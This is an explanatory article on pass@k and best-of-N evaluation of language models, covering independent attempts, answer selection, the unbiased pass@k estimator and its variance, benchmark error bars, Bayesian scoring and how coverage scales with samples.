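# Pass@k and best-of-N: how success rates grow with repeated sampling, and how to measure them

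## What pass@k and best-of-N measure

Pass@k is the probability that a language model gets a problem right at least once in k attempts. In best-of-N, a system draws N answers to the same problem and returns the one that some scorer rates highest. Both depend on variation between attempts, since a model given the same problem twice usually writes two different answers, and one may be right when the other is wrong. Researchers first used pass@k for computer programs, which a test suite can check automatically. They now also use it for mathematics, formal proofs, software agents and safety testing.

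The variation comes from the way a model produces text. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, so the software picks unlikely tokens more often. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that two completions of one coding prompt may differ only in a variable's name. They may also use entirely different algorithms.

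A sample, or attempt, is one complete answer. For an agent, a model that works through a task by issuing commands and editing files, a sample is a whole run from start to finish. For a given problem, prompt and settings, a single sample has a fixed probability p of being correct, called the single-attempt success rate. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by drawing samples and counting the correct ones.

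### From one problem to a benchmark

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so for a single problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a benchmark, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the problems. Three real problems give a feel for it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, printed three programming tasks on which Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, had single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives the rest:

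| Single-attempt success rate p | pass@10 | pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.17 | 0.845 | over 0.999 |
| 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average: 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

The formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging. Averaging the three success rates first and putting 0.358 into the formula would give a pass@10 of 0.988, far above the true 0.631. Extra attempts barely raise the success rate on the easy problem, and its high p does not make the hard problem more likely to be solved.

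Pass@k is also called coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage from precision, the ability to identify a correct answer among the samples, and a system needs both.

### What counts as an independent attempt

Multiplying the failure probabilities together is valid only if the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of the next. Separate draws from the same model are independent when the problem, prompt and settings are fixed, but not when the problem is itself drawn at random from a benchmark. If one of the three Codex problems is picked at random and the first attempt fails, the chance that a second attempt at it succeeds drops from 36% to about 12%, because the failure is evidence that the problem is one of the harder ones.

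Some systems deliberately use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model that attempted the problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. For each subtask, the model wrote 40 candidate programs per round for up to 50 rounds, and the prompts in later rounds included the official judge's verdicts on earlier submissions. The model reached a gold-medal score with at most 2,000 generations per subtask. That result is not a pass@2000, because pass@k assumes independent attempts and the later attempts here had information that the first ones lacked.

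An agent's attempts are independent only if the evaluator resets the environment between runs, because each run leaves behind changed files and other side effects. In their tests on real GitHub issues, Brown and colleagues treated each full run as one sample and made up to 250 independent attempts per issue.

A cruder mistake is to count each unit test as a separate attempt, when all the tests of one program evaluate the same attempt. Jiang and colleagues argue that implementations of pass@k for coding agents have done this. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although neither program works. The paper's arithmetic is correct, but its measurements of the inflation come from synthetic agents, so they give little idea of how common the error is in practice.

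### Returning a single answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct. Chen and colleagues described it as the score of the best of k samples when an oracle that already knows the unit tests picks the sample. This oracle selection always finds a correct sample if there is one. Some real checkers come close, such as proof checkers for formal mathematics and thorough test suites. Word problems in ordinary English usually have no such checker, so the system needs a selection rule, which picks one answer without knowing which are right. The oracle gap is the difference between pass@N and the selection rule's success rate on the same N samples. This gap can be large. With 100 samples per problem from a further-trained version of Codex, oracle selection solved 77.5% of problems, while picking the sample with the highest average token probability solved 44.5%.

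Authors use the term best-of-N in two senses, and some use both in the same paper. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) calls a pass@200 of 60.6% a "best-of-n sampling score", which assumes a perfect judge. Elsewhere it uses best-of-n to mean repeated sampling combined with a verifier, a reward model (a model trained to give answers a quality score) or some other filter. The second usage is more helpful. Under it, best-of-N is a procedure that relies on a fallible scorer, and pass@N is the success rate the procedure would reach if the scorer never made a mistake. Readers should check how answers were selected before comparing a best-of-N figure with other results.

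Majority voting needs no scorer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models reason step by step, sampled many solutions to each question, discarded the reasoning and returned the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with one answer at temperature zero to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. Despite the method's name, the winning answer can have less than half the votes, as long as it has more than any other. The method also requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, whereas two correct programs rarely match character for character.

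### Three problems, ten samples each

Suppose a model answers three arithmetic problems ten times each, with these invented results:

| Problem | Correct answer | Final answers in the ten samples | Correct samples | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 42 | 42 (eight times), 40, 44 | 8 | 42, right |
| B | 15 | 15 (four times), 12 (three times), 18 (twice), 30 | 4 | 15, right |
| C | 7 | 14 (six times), 7 (twice), 9, 21 | 2 | 14, wrong |

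Fourteen of the thirty samples are correct, so single-attempt accuracy is 47%. Every problem has at least one correct sample, so pass@10 on this batch is 100%. The majority vote answers two of the three problems correctly, or 67%.

Voting gets problem B right with only four correct samples because the wrong samples disagree with each other. On C, six samples give the same wrong answer and outnumber the correct ones. If all six wrong samples on B were 12, voting would get B wrong too, and its accuracy would fall to 33%, below that of a single attempt. Since p and pass@k would not change, they can't determine how well voting will do, which also depends on how the errors are distributed. A best-of-10 system could score anything from 0 to 100% on these thirty samples, depending on which answers the scorer picks, because each batch contains both right and wrong answers.

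### Answers drawn and answers submitted

In programming contests, a system may submit several answers but far fewer than it can generate, which falls between returning one answer and having an oracle check them all. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the notation n@k for the percentage of problems solved in this case, when the system draws k samples and submits n of them to the hidden tests. Pass@k is the special case k@k, in which the system submits every sample, so it is an upper bound on the success rate of any method for choosing submissions from those k samples.

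AlphaCode, the DeepMind system in that paper, drew up to a million programs per problem and submitted at most ten. It first discarded the roughly 99% of programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then ran the remaining programs on extra inputs, grouped those that behaved identically, and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest group. This is close to a majority vote, but it compares programs by behaviour because correct programs seldom look alike. The system solved 34.2% of the validation problems.

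OpenAI measured how much the submission limit can matter. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports on o1-ioi, a model that entered the 2024 IOI and generated 10,000 candidate programs per problem. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem, out of a possible 600 points for the contest:

| What went to the judge | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 50 programs picked at random | 156 |
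| 50 programs picked by the selection strategy | 213 |
| All 10,000 programs | 362.14 |

The gold-medal threshold was about 360. Newer models have passed these scores, but the comparison is still unusually clean. A system that "used 10,000 samples" could have finished mid-table or won a gold medal, depending on how many of those samples it submitted to the judge.

### Where the metric came from

Researchers were measuring success over repeated attempts before the name pass@k existed. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in plain English, into C++. The system generated up to 100 candidate translations for each line and searched through the combinations for a program that compiled and passed the public tests. The paper reported the "success rate at B", the share of programs that the system got right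 within B trials. With 100 trials, success rose from about 25% to 44.7%. This measure differs from modern pass@k in two ways. The system tried combinations in order of estimated probability, with adjustments after compiler errors, instead of drawing them independently. It also had to commit to one final program, which then had to pass hidden tests as well.

Two years later, Chen and colleagues made the metric standard in the paper that introduced Codex. They credited it to Kulal's group, called it pass@k, and supplied the unbiased estimator that nearly everyone now uses to compute it from a finite number of samples. At the time, researchers mostly graded generated code by its textual overlap with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that correct and incorrect programs often got similar overlap scores, and they argued for running the code instead. The paper also introduced HumanEval,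 a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples.

### Who uses it now

Evaluators need repeated samples even to report a single-attempt score, because one attempt per problem is a noisy measurement. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, runs each model three times on most items and reports the average as pass@1. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the grading rubric.

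For developers, the choice of k depends on the product. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) says that pass@1 reflects what a user would experience from a single query. Pass@k at larger k is the relevant measure when a proof checker or test suite can filter the answers before anyone sees them.

Researchers who train models to reason use pass@k for a different purpose. *AGPO* (2026) describes it as the widely adopted measure of a model's "reasoning capability boundary", and *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses it to test whether a correct line of reasoning exists anywhere among the answers a model might give. But this boundary moves with k. As Brown and colleagues note, any model that gives every possible text some probability, however small, would solve everything with unlimited samples.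 *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a problem outside a model's capability if the model's success rate on it is below about 0.023, since 128 straight failures would roughly rule out a higher rate. Codex's hardest example, with p = 0.005, is below that threshold, yet at least one of 128 samples would solve it about 47% of the time.

In safety testing, the repeated attempts often come from an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) over n attempts. The model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n, so its success rate is one minus the attacker's pass@n. Repeated attempts also matter when measuring dangerous skills. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary report of OpenAI's figures, the model solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test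 of reverse-engineering compiled programs, on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The four-attempt rate is the more relevant measure of risk if an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked.

Repeated sampling can also produce harmful behaviour without an attacker. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the fact that developers test models on far fewer queries than the public will send. If a harmful behaviour occurs on average once in 100,000 queries, and the queries are independent, it has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries but is almost certain to appear among a million queries from users.

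## Estimating pass@k without bias

An evaluator can't observe p directly, only that c of the n samples for a problem were correct. One obvious way to estimate pass@k from that count is very noisy, and the other is too low on average. The estimator that Chen and colleagues published with Codex removes the bias and also reduces the noise when n is larger than k.

### Two flawed methods

An evaluator who wants pass@10 can draw ten samples per problem, score the problem 1 if any of them is correct and 0 otherwise, and average the scores. This estimate is unbiased, since a problem scores 1 with probability equal to its pass@10, but it is noisy. A problem whose true pass@10 is 0.65 scores either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.48. The method also ignores how many samples are correct, so one correct sample out of ten earns the same score as nine.

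The alternative is to draw n > k samples and replace p in the formula with the observed success rate c/n, which gives the plug-in estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. Chen and colleagues noted that this estimate is biased.

The plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low on average because of Jensen's inequality. For a convex function (one whose graph bends upward), the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. The failure rate (1 − x)^k is convex in x when k is 2 or more, so although c/n equals p on average, (1 − c/n)^k is on average larger than the true failure rate, (1 − p)^k. Suppose p is 0.5, k is 2, and the observed rate is 0.3 half the time and 0.7 the other half. The estimated failure rates are 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.29, but the true failure rate is 0.25. The bias disappears when k is 1, because the graph is a straight line, and when p is 0 or 1.

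The plug-in formula gives the chance of at least one hit when someone picks k times, with replacement, from the n recorded samples. Some of those picks repeat an earlier wrong sample, which wastes an attempt. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) write in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that, for a related metric, reusing an observed run is not equivalent to obtaining a fresh one.

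### Counting subsets

The fix is to pick without putting anything back. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(n, k) possible groups of k samples, C(n − c, k) consist entirely of wrong samples. The share of groups that contain at least one correct sample is therefore

estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

To see that this is unbiased, take any group of k samples chosen before anyone looks at the results, such as samples 3, 8 and 11 when k = 3. The samples are independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The ratio C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is the average, over all groups, of an indicator that equals 1 when the whole group fails and 0 otherwise. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so the ratio has expected value (1 − p)^k. Overlap between groups affects the variance of the estimate but not its expected value.

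The same result comes out of the algebra. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, state it in one line, and the steps are short. The count c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of the ratio is

Σ C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c) · C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), summed over c from 0 to n − k.

The identity C(n, c) · C(n − c, k) = C(n, k) · C(n − k, c) cancels the denominator. This leaves (1 − p)^k times the sum of all probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, and that sum is 1.

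The proof assumes that the samples are independent and share the same p, and that n is at least k. When n is less than k, no unbiased estimator exists, because the expected value of any function of c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. Jiang and colleagues also assume that n is reasonably large relative to k, but this affects only the noise. The estimator is unbiased even at n = k, where there is only one group and the formula reduces to the yes-or-no method.

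Like the formula, the estimator has to be applied to each problem before averaging. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) states this for its own curves.

### Worked examples

If n = 10, c = 1 and k = 5, half of all groups of five include the one correct sample, so the unbiased estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.50. The plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41.

Bias is a property of an estimator's average over all possible batches, so one batch can't show it. With p = 0.5, n = 3 and k = 2, the possible batches are easy to list. The true pass@2 is 0.75.

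| Correct samples c | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.667 |

The plug-in estimate varies slightly less here than the unbiased one, with a standard deviation of 0.30 against 0.32. Its typical error on a single problem, counting both bias and noise, is also slightly smaller (0.315 against 0.323). The problem with the plug-in formula is its bias, although *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, rejects it for excessive variance. Averaging over many problems reduces the noise but not the bias. With 100 problems like this one, the typical error is 0.03 for the unbiased estimate and 0.09 for the plug-in.

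The bias also depends on n, which makes plug-in scores hard to compare across papers. The next table is for a problem with p = 0.1 and a true pass@10 of 0.65:

| Samples drawn n | Plug-in estimate, on average | Unbiased estimate, on average | Standard deviation of the unbiased estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

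With the plug-in formula, a model would appear to improve from 0.49 to 0.64 just because somebody drew more samples from it.

### Computing the estimate

Chen and colleagues warned that evaluating the formula directly involves very large numbers and is numerically unstable. With 10,000 samples per problem and k = 1,000, C(n, k) has about 1,400 digits, far more than ordinary floating-point arithmetic can hold. Cancelling the factorials gives a product of c ordinary fractions instead:

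C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/n) · (1 − k/(n − 1)) · … · (1 − k/(n − c + 1)).

Each factor has a simple meaning. Pick k of the n samples at random and ask whether all the correct ones escaped the pick. The first correct sample escapes with probability 1 − k/n. If it did, n − 1 places remain and k of them are still in the pick, so the next correct sample escapes with probability 1 − k/(n − 1), and so on. In Python:

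```python
def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    if n - c < k:
        return 1.0
    all_wrong = 1.0
    for i in range(n - c + 1, n + 1):
        all_wrong *= 1 - k / i
    return 1 - all_wrong
```

The function first checks whether fewer than k samples are wrong. If so, every group of k must include a correct one, so the estimate is exactly 1. With n = 10 and k = 8, three correct samples are enough for an estimate of 1, even on a problem with a modest success rate. The estimator is still right on average across batches, because batches with fewer correct samples give lower estimates.

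### How noisy the estimate is

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, worked out the variance for one problem at the two ends of the range:

- At k = 1 it is p(1 − p)/n, the usual variance of an observed proportion.
- At k = n it is (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n), the variance of a single yes-or-no result.

In between, the variance depends on how much the groups overlap. Two groups that share r samples contain 2k − r different samples, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^(2k − r). Two groups with nothing in common are independent and add nothing to the variance. Milletarì and Kundu's exact formula comes to

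variance = Σ w(r) · [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], summed over r from 1 to k,

where w(r) is the probability that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r samples. Drawing more samples makes overlap rarer. In the example with p = 0.1 and k = 10, going from 10 samples to 20 cuts the variance from 0.227 to 0.086. Splitting the 20 samples into two separate batches of ten would only halve it, to 0.114.

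That is a good argument for drawing at least twice as many samples as the largest k reported. *QuestA* follows this rule, and Chen and colleagues use the same ratio, with n = 200 for k up to 100. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) gives a worst-case bound on the variance of a benchmark's average score. It assumes that every problem has the value of p that makes the variance largest, then divides that variance by the number of problems. For the 164 problems of HumanEval, the resulting 95% margin is about 7.7 percentage points with n = k, 5 with n = 2k, and 3.4 with n = 4k. Real margins are smaller because benchmarks contain many problems that a model nearly always or nearly never solves.

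A common shortcut is the delta method, which approximates the variance by treating the pass@k curve as a straight line near p. It gives k² p (1 − p)^(2k − 1)/n. *MaP* (2025), a framework for evaluating models during training, calls this type of approximation highly accurate for sufficiently large n. In the example above, it is about 2% too low with 200 samples but about 40% too low with 10. The exact formula takes little compute, so there is little reason to use the shortcut.

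All of these formulas contain the unknown p. Evaluators usually substitute c/n, which fails when c is 0 or n because the estimated error is then zero, even though ten failures in a row don't prove that a problem is impossible. One remedy is to estimate p as (c + ½)/(n + 1), known as Jeffreys smoothing. Singh and Singh show how much the choice can matter, using Brown and colleagues' published samples from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On 87 of 140 programming-contest problems, the model got none of 10,000 samples right. Setting p = 0 for those 87 problems gives a failure rate of 0.713 at k = 1,000, while smoothing the estimates for all 140 problems gives 0.678, a difference of 3.5 percentage points.

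Estimates at different k from the same samples are not independent either. Kazdan and colleagues point out that n and c determine a problem's estimate at every k. A lucky batch of samples therefore raises the estimates at every k, so if one model beats another at k = 5, 10 and 20 on the same samples, those wins are not three independent pieces of evidence that it is better.

### Error bars for a whole benchmark

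An error bar on a benchmark score can describe two different things. It can show how far the score would move if the evaluator ran the same problems again, or how far it would move with a fresh set of problems of the same kind. For M problems with n samples each, Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the average success rate as follows:

variance = (variance of p between problems)/M + (average of p(1 − p))/(nM).

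The between-problem part comes from which problems happen to be in the benchmark, and more samples per problem don't reduce it. The within-problem part comes from the randomness of the model's answers and shrinks as n grows. Only the within-problem part applies when rerunning the same benchmark, but both apply to new problems. The same split works for pass@k at larger k, with each problem's pass@k in place of p.

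Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 problems whose success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 0.4825. The standard error, the typical size of the error in that average, was 0.073 for new problems and 0.020 for a rerun of the same problems. When they treated all 400 attempts as separate problems, they got a standard error of 0.025, which is about 2.9 times too small for new problems and somewhat too large for a rerun.

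Few people need the formula in practice, because they can get error bars that cover new problems by resampling whole problems. An evaluator draws M problems from the benchmark with replacement, keeps all n outcomes for each, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recomputed scores is the interval. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of office-type tasks for agents, does this for pass@1 with 20 runs per task. It adds no separate term for the randomness of the runs, since the observed counts already include it. *Emergent retokenization symmetry* uses a quicker version, the standard deviation of the per-problem estimates divided by √M.

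Resampling the individual attempts is riskier. Each resampled batch contains duplicates, so the unbiased estimator's average over these batches is exactly the plug-in estimate. As a result, the interval is too low.

When two models attempt the same problems, evaluators should compare them problem by problem. Milletarì and Kundu did this for the open model Qwen-3.8-27B before and after further training on tasks like Thinkingbox's. On the booking tasks, the success rate rose from 0.534 to 0.627, and each score had a standard error of more than 0.03. The standard error of the difference was only 0.011, because much of the uncertainty in each score comes from the mix of easy and hard tasks, which was the same for both models. Across the benchmark, the trained model was clearly better at pass@1. At pass@5 and pass@20, the 95% intervals for the difference included zero. The models may still differ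 at larger k, but about 500 tasks with 20 runs each were too few to separate them.

### How many samples a sample is worth

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, turn the same split into a single number, borrowed from survey statistics. Pollsters know that interviewing five people in one household tells them less than interviewing five strangers, because members of a household resemble each other. Samples of one problem resemble each other too, since they share its difficulty. The measure of resemblance is the intraclass correlation ρ, defined as the variance of p between problems divided by s(1 − s), where s is the average success rate. It is 0 if all problems are equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model solves each problem either always or never. For estimating the average success rate, n samples of each problem are worth

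n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

samples that each come from a different problem. This effective number of samples can never exceed 1/ρ.

The formula agrees well with the simulation by Milletarì and Kundu. Success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 give ρ = 1/3, so the careless error bar should be about 2.7 times too small. They found that it was 2.9 times too small.

Bay and Yearick then measured ρ on Brown and colleagues' data, which has 10,000 samples for each problem:

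| Benchmark | Model | Average success rate | ρ (95% interval) | Limit 1/ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.41 (0.24–0.54) | 2.5 |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 2.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.61 (0.54–0.66) | 1.6 |

So when we generalise from the benchmark to new problems, ten thousand samples of one problem are worth only about two independent ones. For scoring a fixed benchmark, all 10,000 count, and they give each problem's p with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The limit also doesn't mean that later attempts are less likely to succeed. Bay and Yearick checked this on a separate set of samples, in which a small Llama model attempted 500 mathematics problems in five sessions of 256 attempts each. The correlation left after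 accounting for each problem's difficulty was about 0.0007, so attempts at a given problem were effectively independent.

Bay and Yearick advise drawing about 1/ρ samples per problem and using the rest of the budget for more problems. This is sensible for pass@1. With ρ = 0.5, going from one sample per problem to an unlimited number cuts the standard error by 29%, and so does doubling the number of problems with one sample each. But the advice doesn't apply to pass@k, because estimating it without bias requires at least k samples of every problem. Sometimes there are also no more problems to add. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that many evaluators use as a benchmark, has only 30 problems a year.

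### The Bayesian alternative

Small contests like AIME are where Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, think evaluators should stop ranking models by pass@k. They propose to treat each problem's p as an unknown with a probability distribution of its own. Before any samples, every value of p is equally likely (a uniform prior). After c correct samples out of n, the best estimate of p is m = (c + 1)/(n + 2). The model's score is the average of m over the M problems, with variance

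(1/M²) · Σ m(1 − m)/(n + 3), summed over the problems.

An evaluator can use this to calculate a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, and can decline to rank two models whose intervals overlap. The method also works for graded answers, such as partly correct ones or refusals, and it can use results from an older version of a model as a starting point.

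They argue that pass@k is noisy, especially when k is close to n, and that the noise scrambles rankings. They ran language models 80 times on each question from four mathematics contests and measured how many runs a ranking took to settle into its final order. In a comparison of 11 models on the HMMT contest, their score needed 44 runs on average, while the best of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 needed about 70. On BrUMO, another contest, the averages were 27 and about 49. They also argue that pass@k has no closed formula for its variance, so evaluators have to use slow resampling instead.

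Part of this argument is weak because the "final order" was the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 runs, which is pass@1. The test therefore measures how quickly pass@8 reproduces a pass@1 ranking, and the two can disagree for good reason. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. B scores higher at pass@1 (0.60 to 0.50), but A scores higher at pass@8 (0.996 to 0.60), and no amount of sampling will make those rankings agree. However, Hariri and colleagues also ran simulations in which all the measures ended up with the same ranking, and pass@k was still slower to reach it, so noise does slow it down.

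The Bayesian part also contributes less than the title suggests. The paper proves that, with a uniform prior and the same n for every model, it gives the same ranking as plain average accuracy. The faster convergence comes from using pass@1 instead of pass@k. If n differs between models, the uniform prior can reverse the order, because it moves every score towards one half, most strongly when n is small. For example, a model with 30% accuracy over 4 samples per problem scores 0.37, while a model with 32% accuracy over 80 samples scores 0.32.

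The variance formula leaves out variation between problems, so the credible intervals describe a rerun of the same questions and are too narrow for claims about mathematics problems in general. Milletarì and Kundu give an exact variance formula for pass@k, and Hariri and colleagues' own software includes credible intervals for it.

Average accuracy is the better metric for comparing how well models give single answers. It needs fewer samples than pass@8, which adds noise but no relevant information. Even with average accuracy, ranking two close models correctly takes many runs. In the simulations, two models with true success rates of 0.608 and 0.621 on 30 questions were ranked correctly only 84% of the time after 80 runs, and reaching 95% took about 200 runs.

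### What to disclose

A pass@k figure means little without the details of how the evaluator produced it. Singh and Singh make the point that p belongs to the whole evaluation, so that changing the prompt, the length limit, the code that extracts the answer or the scorer changes the quantity being measured. A report should give at least the following:

- Both n and k, and which estimator turned one into the other. "Pass@10" from 10 samples and from 200 samples are very different measurements.
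- The temperature and other sampling settings. If the evaluators tried several temperatures and kept the best result, they should say so, as Chen and colleagues did for the rival model GPT-Neo.
- The verifier that decided which samples were correct, such as a test suite, an answer key or another model, along with the prompt and any limit on length.
- Error bars, with a statement of whether they cover a rerun of the same problems or new problems as well.

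Publishing n and c for every problem is even better, because anyone can then compute pass@k for any k up to n, along with either kind of error bar.

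## How the success rate grows with more samples

In 2024 Brown and colleagues took up to 10,000 samples for each of several hundred problems, enough to plot pass@k as k varied over four orders of magnitude. The models they tested are old now, but much of the later work on the shape of the curve still uses the data from this study.

### The 2024 measurements

The study used five sets of problems. Three were mathematical: GSM8K, the harder competition problems of MATH, and MiniF2F-MATH, which restates MATH problems in the formal language Lean so that a proof checker can verify the answers. The other two were CodeContests, which contains programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Lite, which contains real GitHub issues for an agent to fix. Two of Meta's Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four sets. The SWE-bench Lite issues were too long for those models, so DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct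 attempted them, making only 250 attempts per issue to limit the cost.

Coverage rose smoothly on all five. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat all three models when everyone had a single attempt, and all three overtook that score once they had enough attempts. Brown and colleagues then tried other models, many of them much smaller, on MATH and CodeContests. Some of the results:

| Problems | Model | One sample | Largest number of samples |
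| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | All eight Pythia models | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

On SWE-bench Lite, a fairly weak model given 250 attempts per issue solved more issues than the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. The test suites for 34 issues gave inconsistent results, but the trend was the same without those issues.

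The gains of the small models look dramatic partly because their success rates start near zero. Gemma-2B's rate rose more than 300-fold, but it still solved only ten problems out of 140. Pythia-160M solved over half of a set of competition problems, which is surprising for a model with only 160 million parameters. Some of its successes may be lucky guesses, since the grader checked only the final answer and 10,000 attempts allow many guesses.

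The Pythia models are the exception to the general pattern. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and none wrote a correct program for any CodeContests problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained less code than the other models' did.

### The exponentiated power law

Brown and colleagues summarised most of their curves with a formula that has two fitted constants:

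coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b), with a and b both negative.

The form comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which used it to relate success on coding problems to training compute. Taking logarithms gives −log(coverage) ≈ −a·k^b, a power law in k. The quantity −log(coverage) is zero when coverage is 100% and grows as coverage falls. Coverage at one sample is exp(a), and b determines how quickly coverage rises with k, since each doubling of k multiplies −log(coverage) by 2^b.

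*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) fitted the formula to the Pythia models on MATH. For Pythia-160M, the fit gave a = −6.591 and b = −0.280. With these constants, the formula predicts a coverage of 0.14% with one sample and 61% with 10,000, against measured values of 0.27% and 57%. The prediction is close at 10,000 samples but only about half the measured value at one sample.

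The formula traces an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of k. The curve is steepest at 37% coverage and looks nearly straight around that point, which is why people often describe coverage as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the samples adds the same number of percentage points. For Pythia-160M, each doubling adds about 7 points at the steepest part of the curve.

Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family have similar S-shaped coverage curves on the same task, shifted sideways. If the curves differ only by that shift, going from, say, 20% to 40% coverage requires increasing the number of samples by about the same factor for a small model as for a large one. The similarity is only rough. In the fits by Schaeffer and colleagues, the magnitude of b rises steadily with model size, from 0.194 for Pythia-70M to 0.370 for Pythia-12B.

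The formula fits some curves badly, most clearly the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. Brown and colleagues concede that their laws are less exact than the scaling laws for training. The formula also can't describe a model that will never solve some of the problems, because when b is negative it always approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

### Reasoning models and agents

The recent measurements use far fewer attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, on 290 very hard mathematics problems. The answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so a model has almost no chance of guessing one. The article also covers 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web:

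| Runs | GPT-5 | Gain from doubling (points) | ChatGPT Agent | Gain from doubling (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

Each doubling adds less than the one before, so growth is slower than log-linear. The exponentiated power law also flattens at high coverage, but it requires every doubling to shrink −log(coverage) by the same percentage. For GPT-5, the first doubling shrank it by 14% and the last by 4%. If all five doublings had shrunk it by 14%, GPT-5 would have solved 56% of the problems in 32 runs instead of 46%. For ChatGPT Agent, the reduction per doubling fell less, from 17% to 11%.

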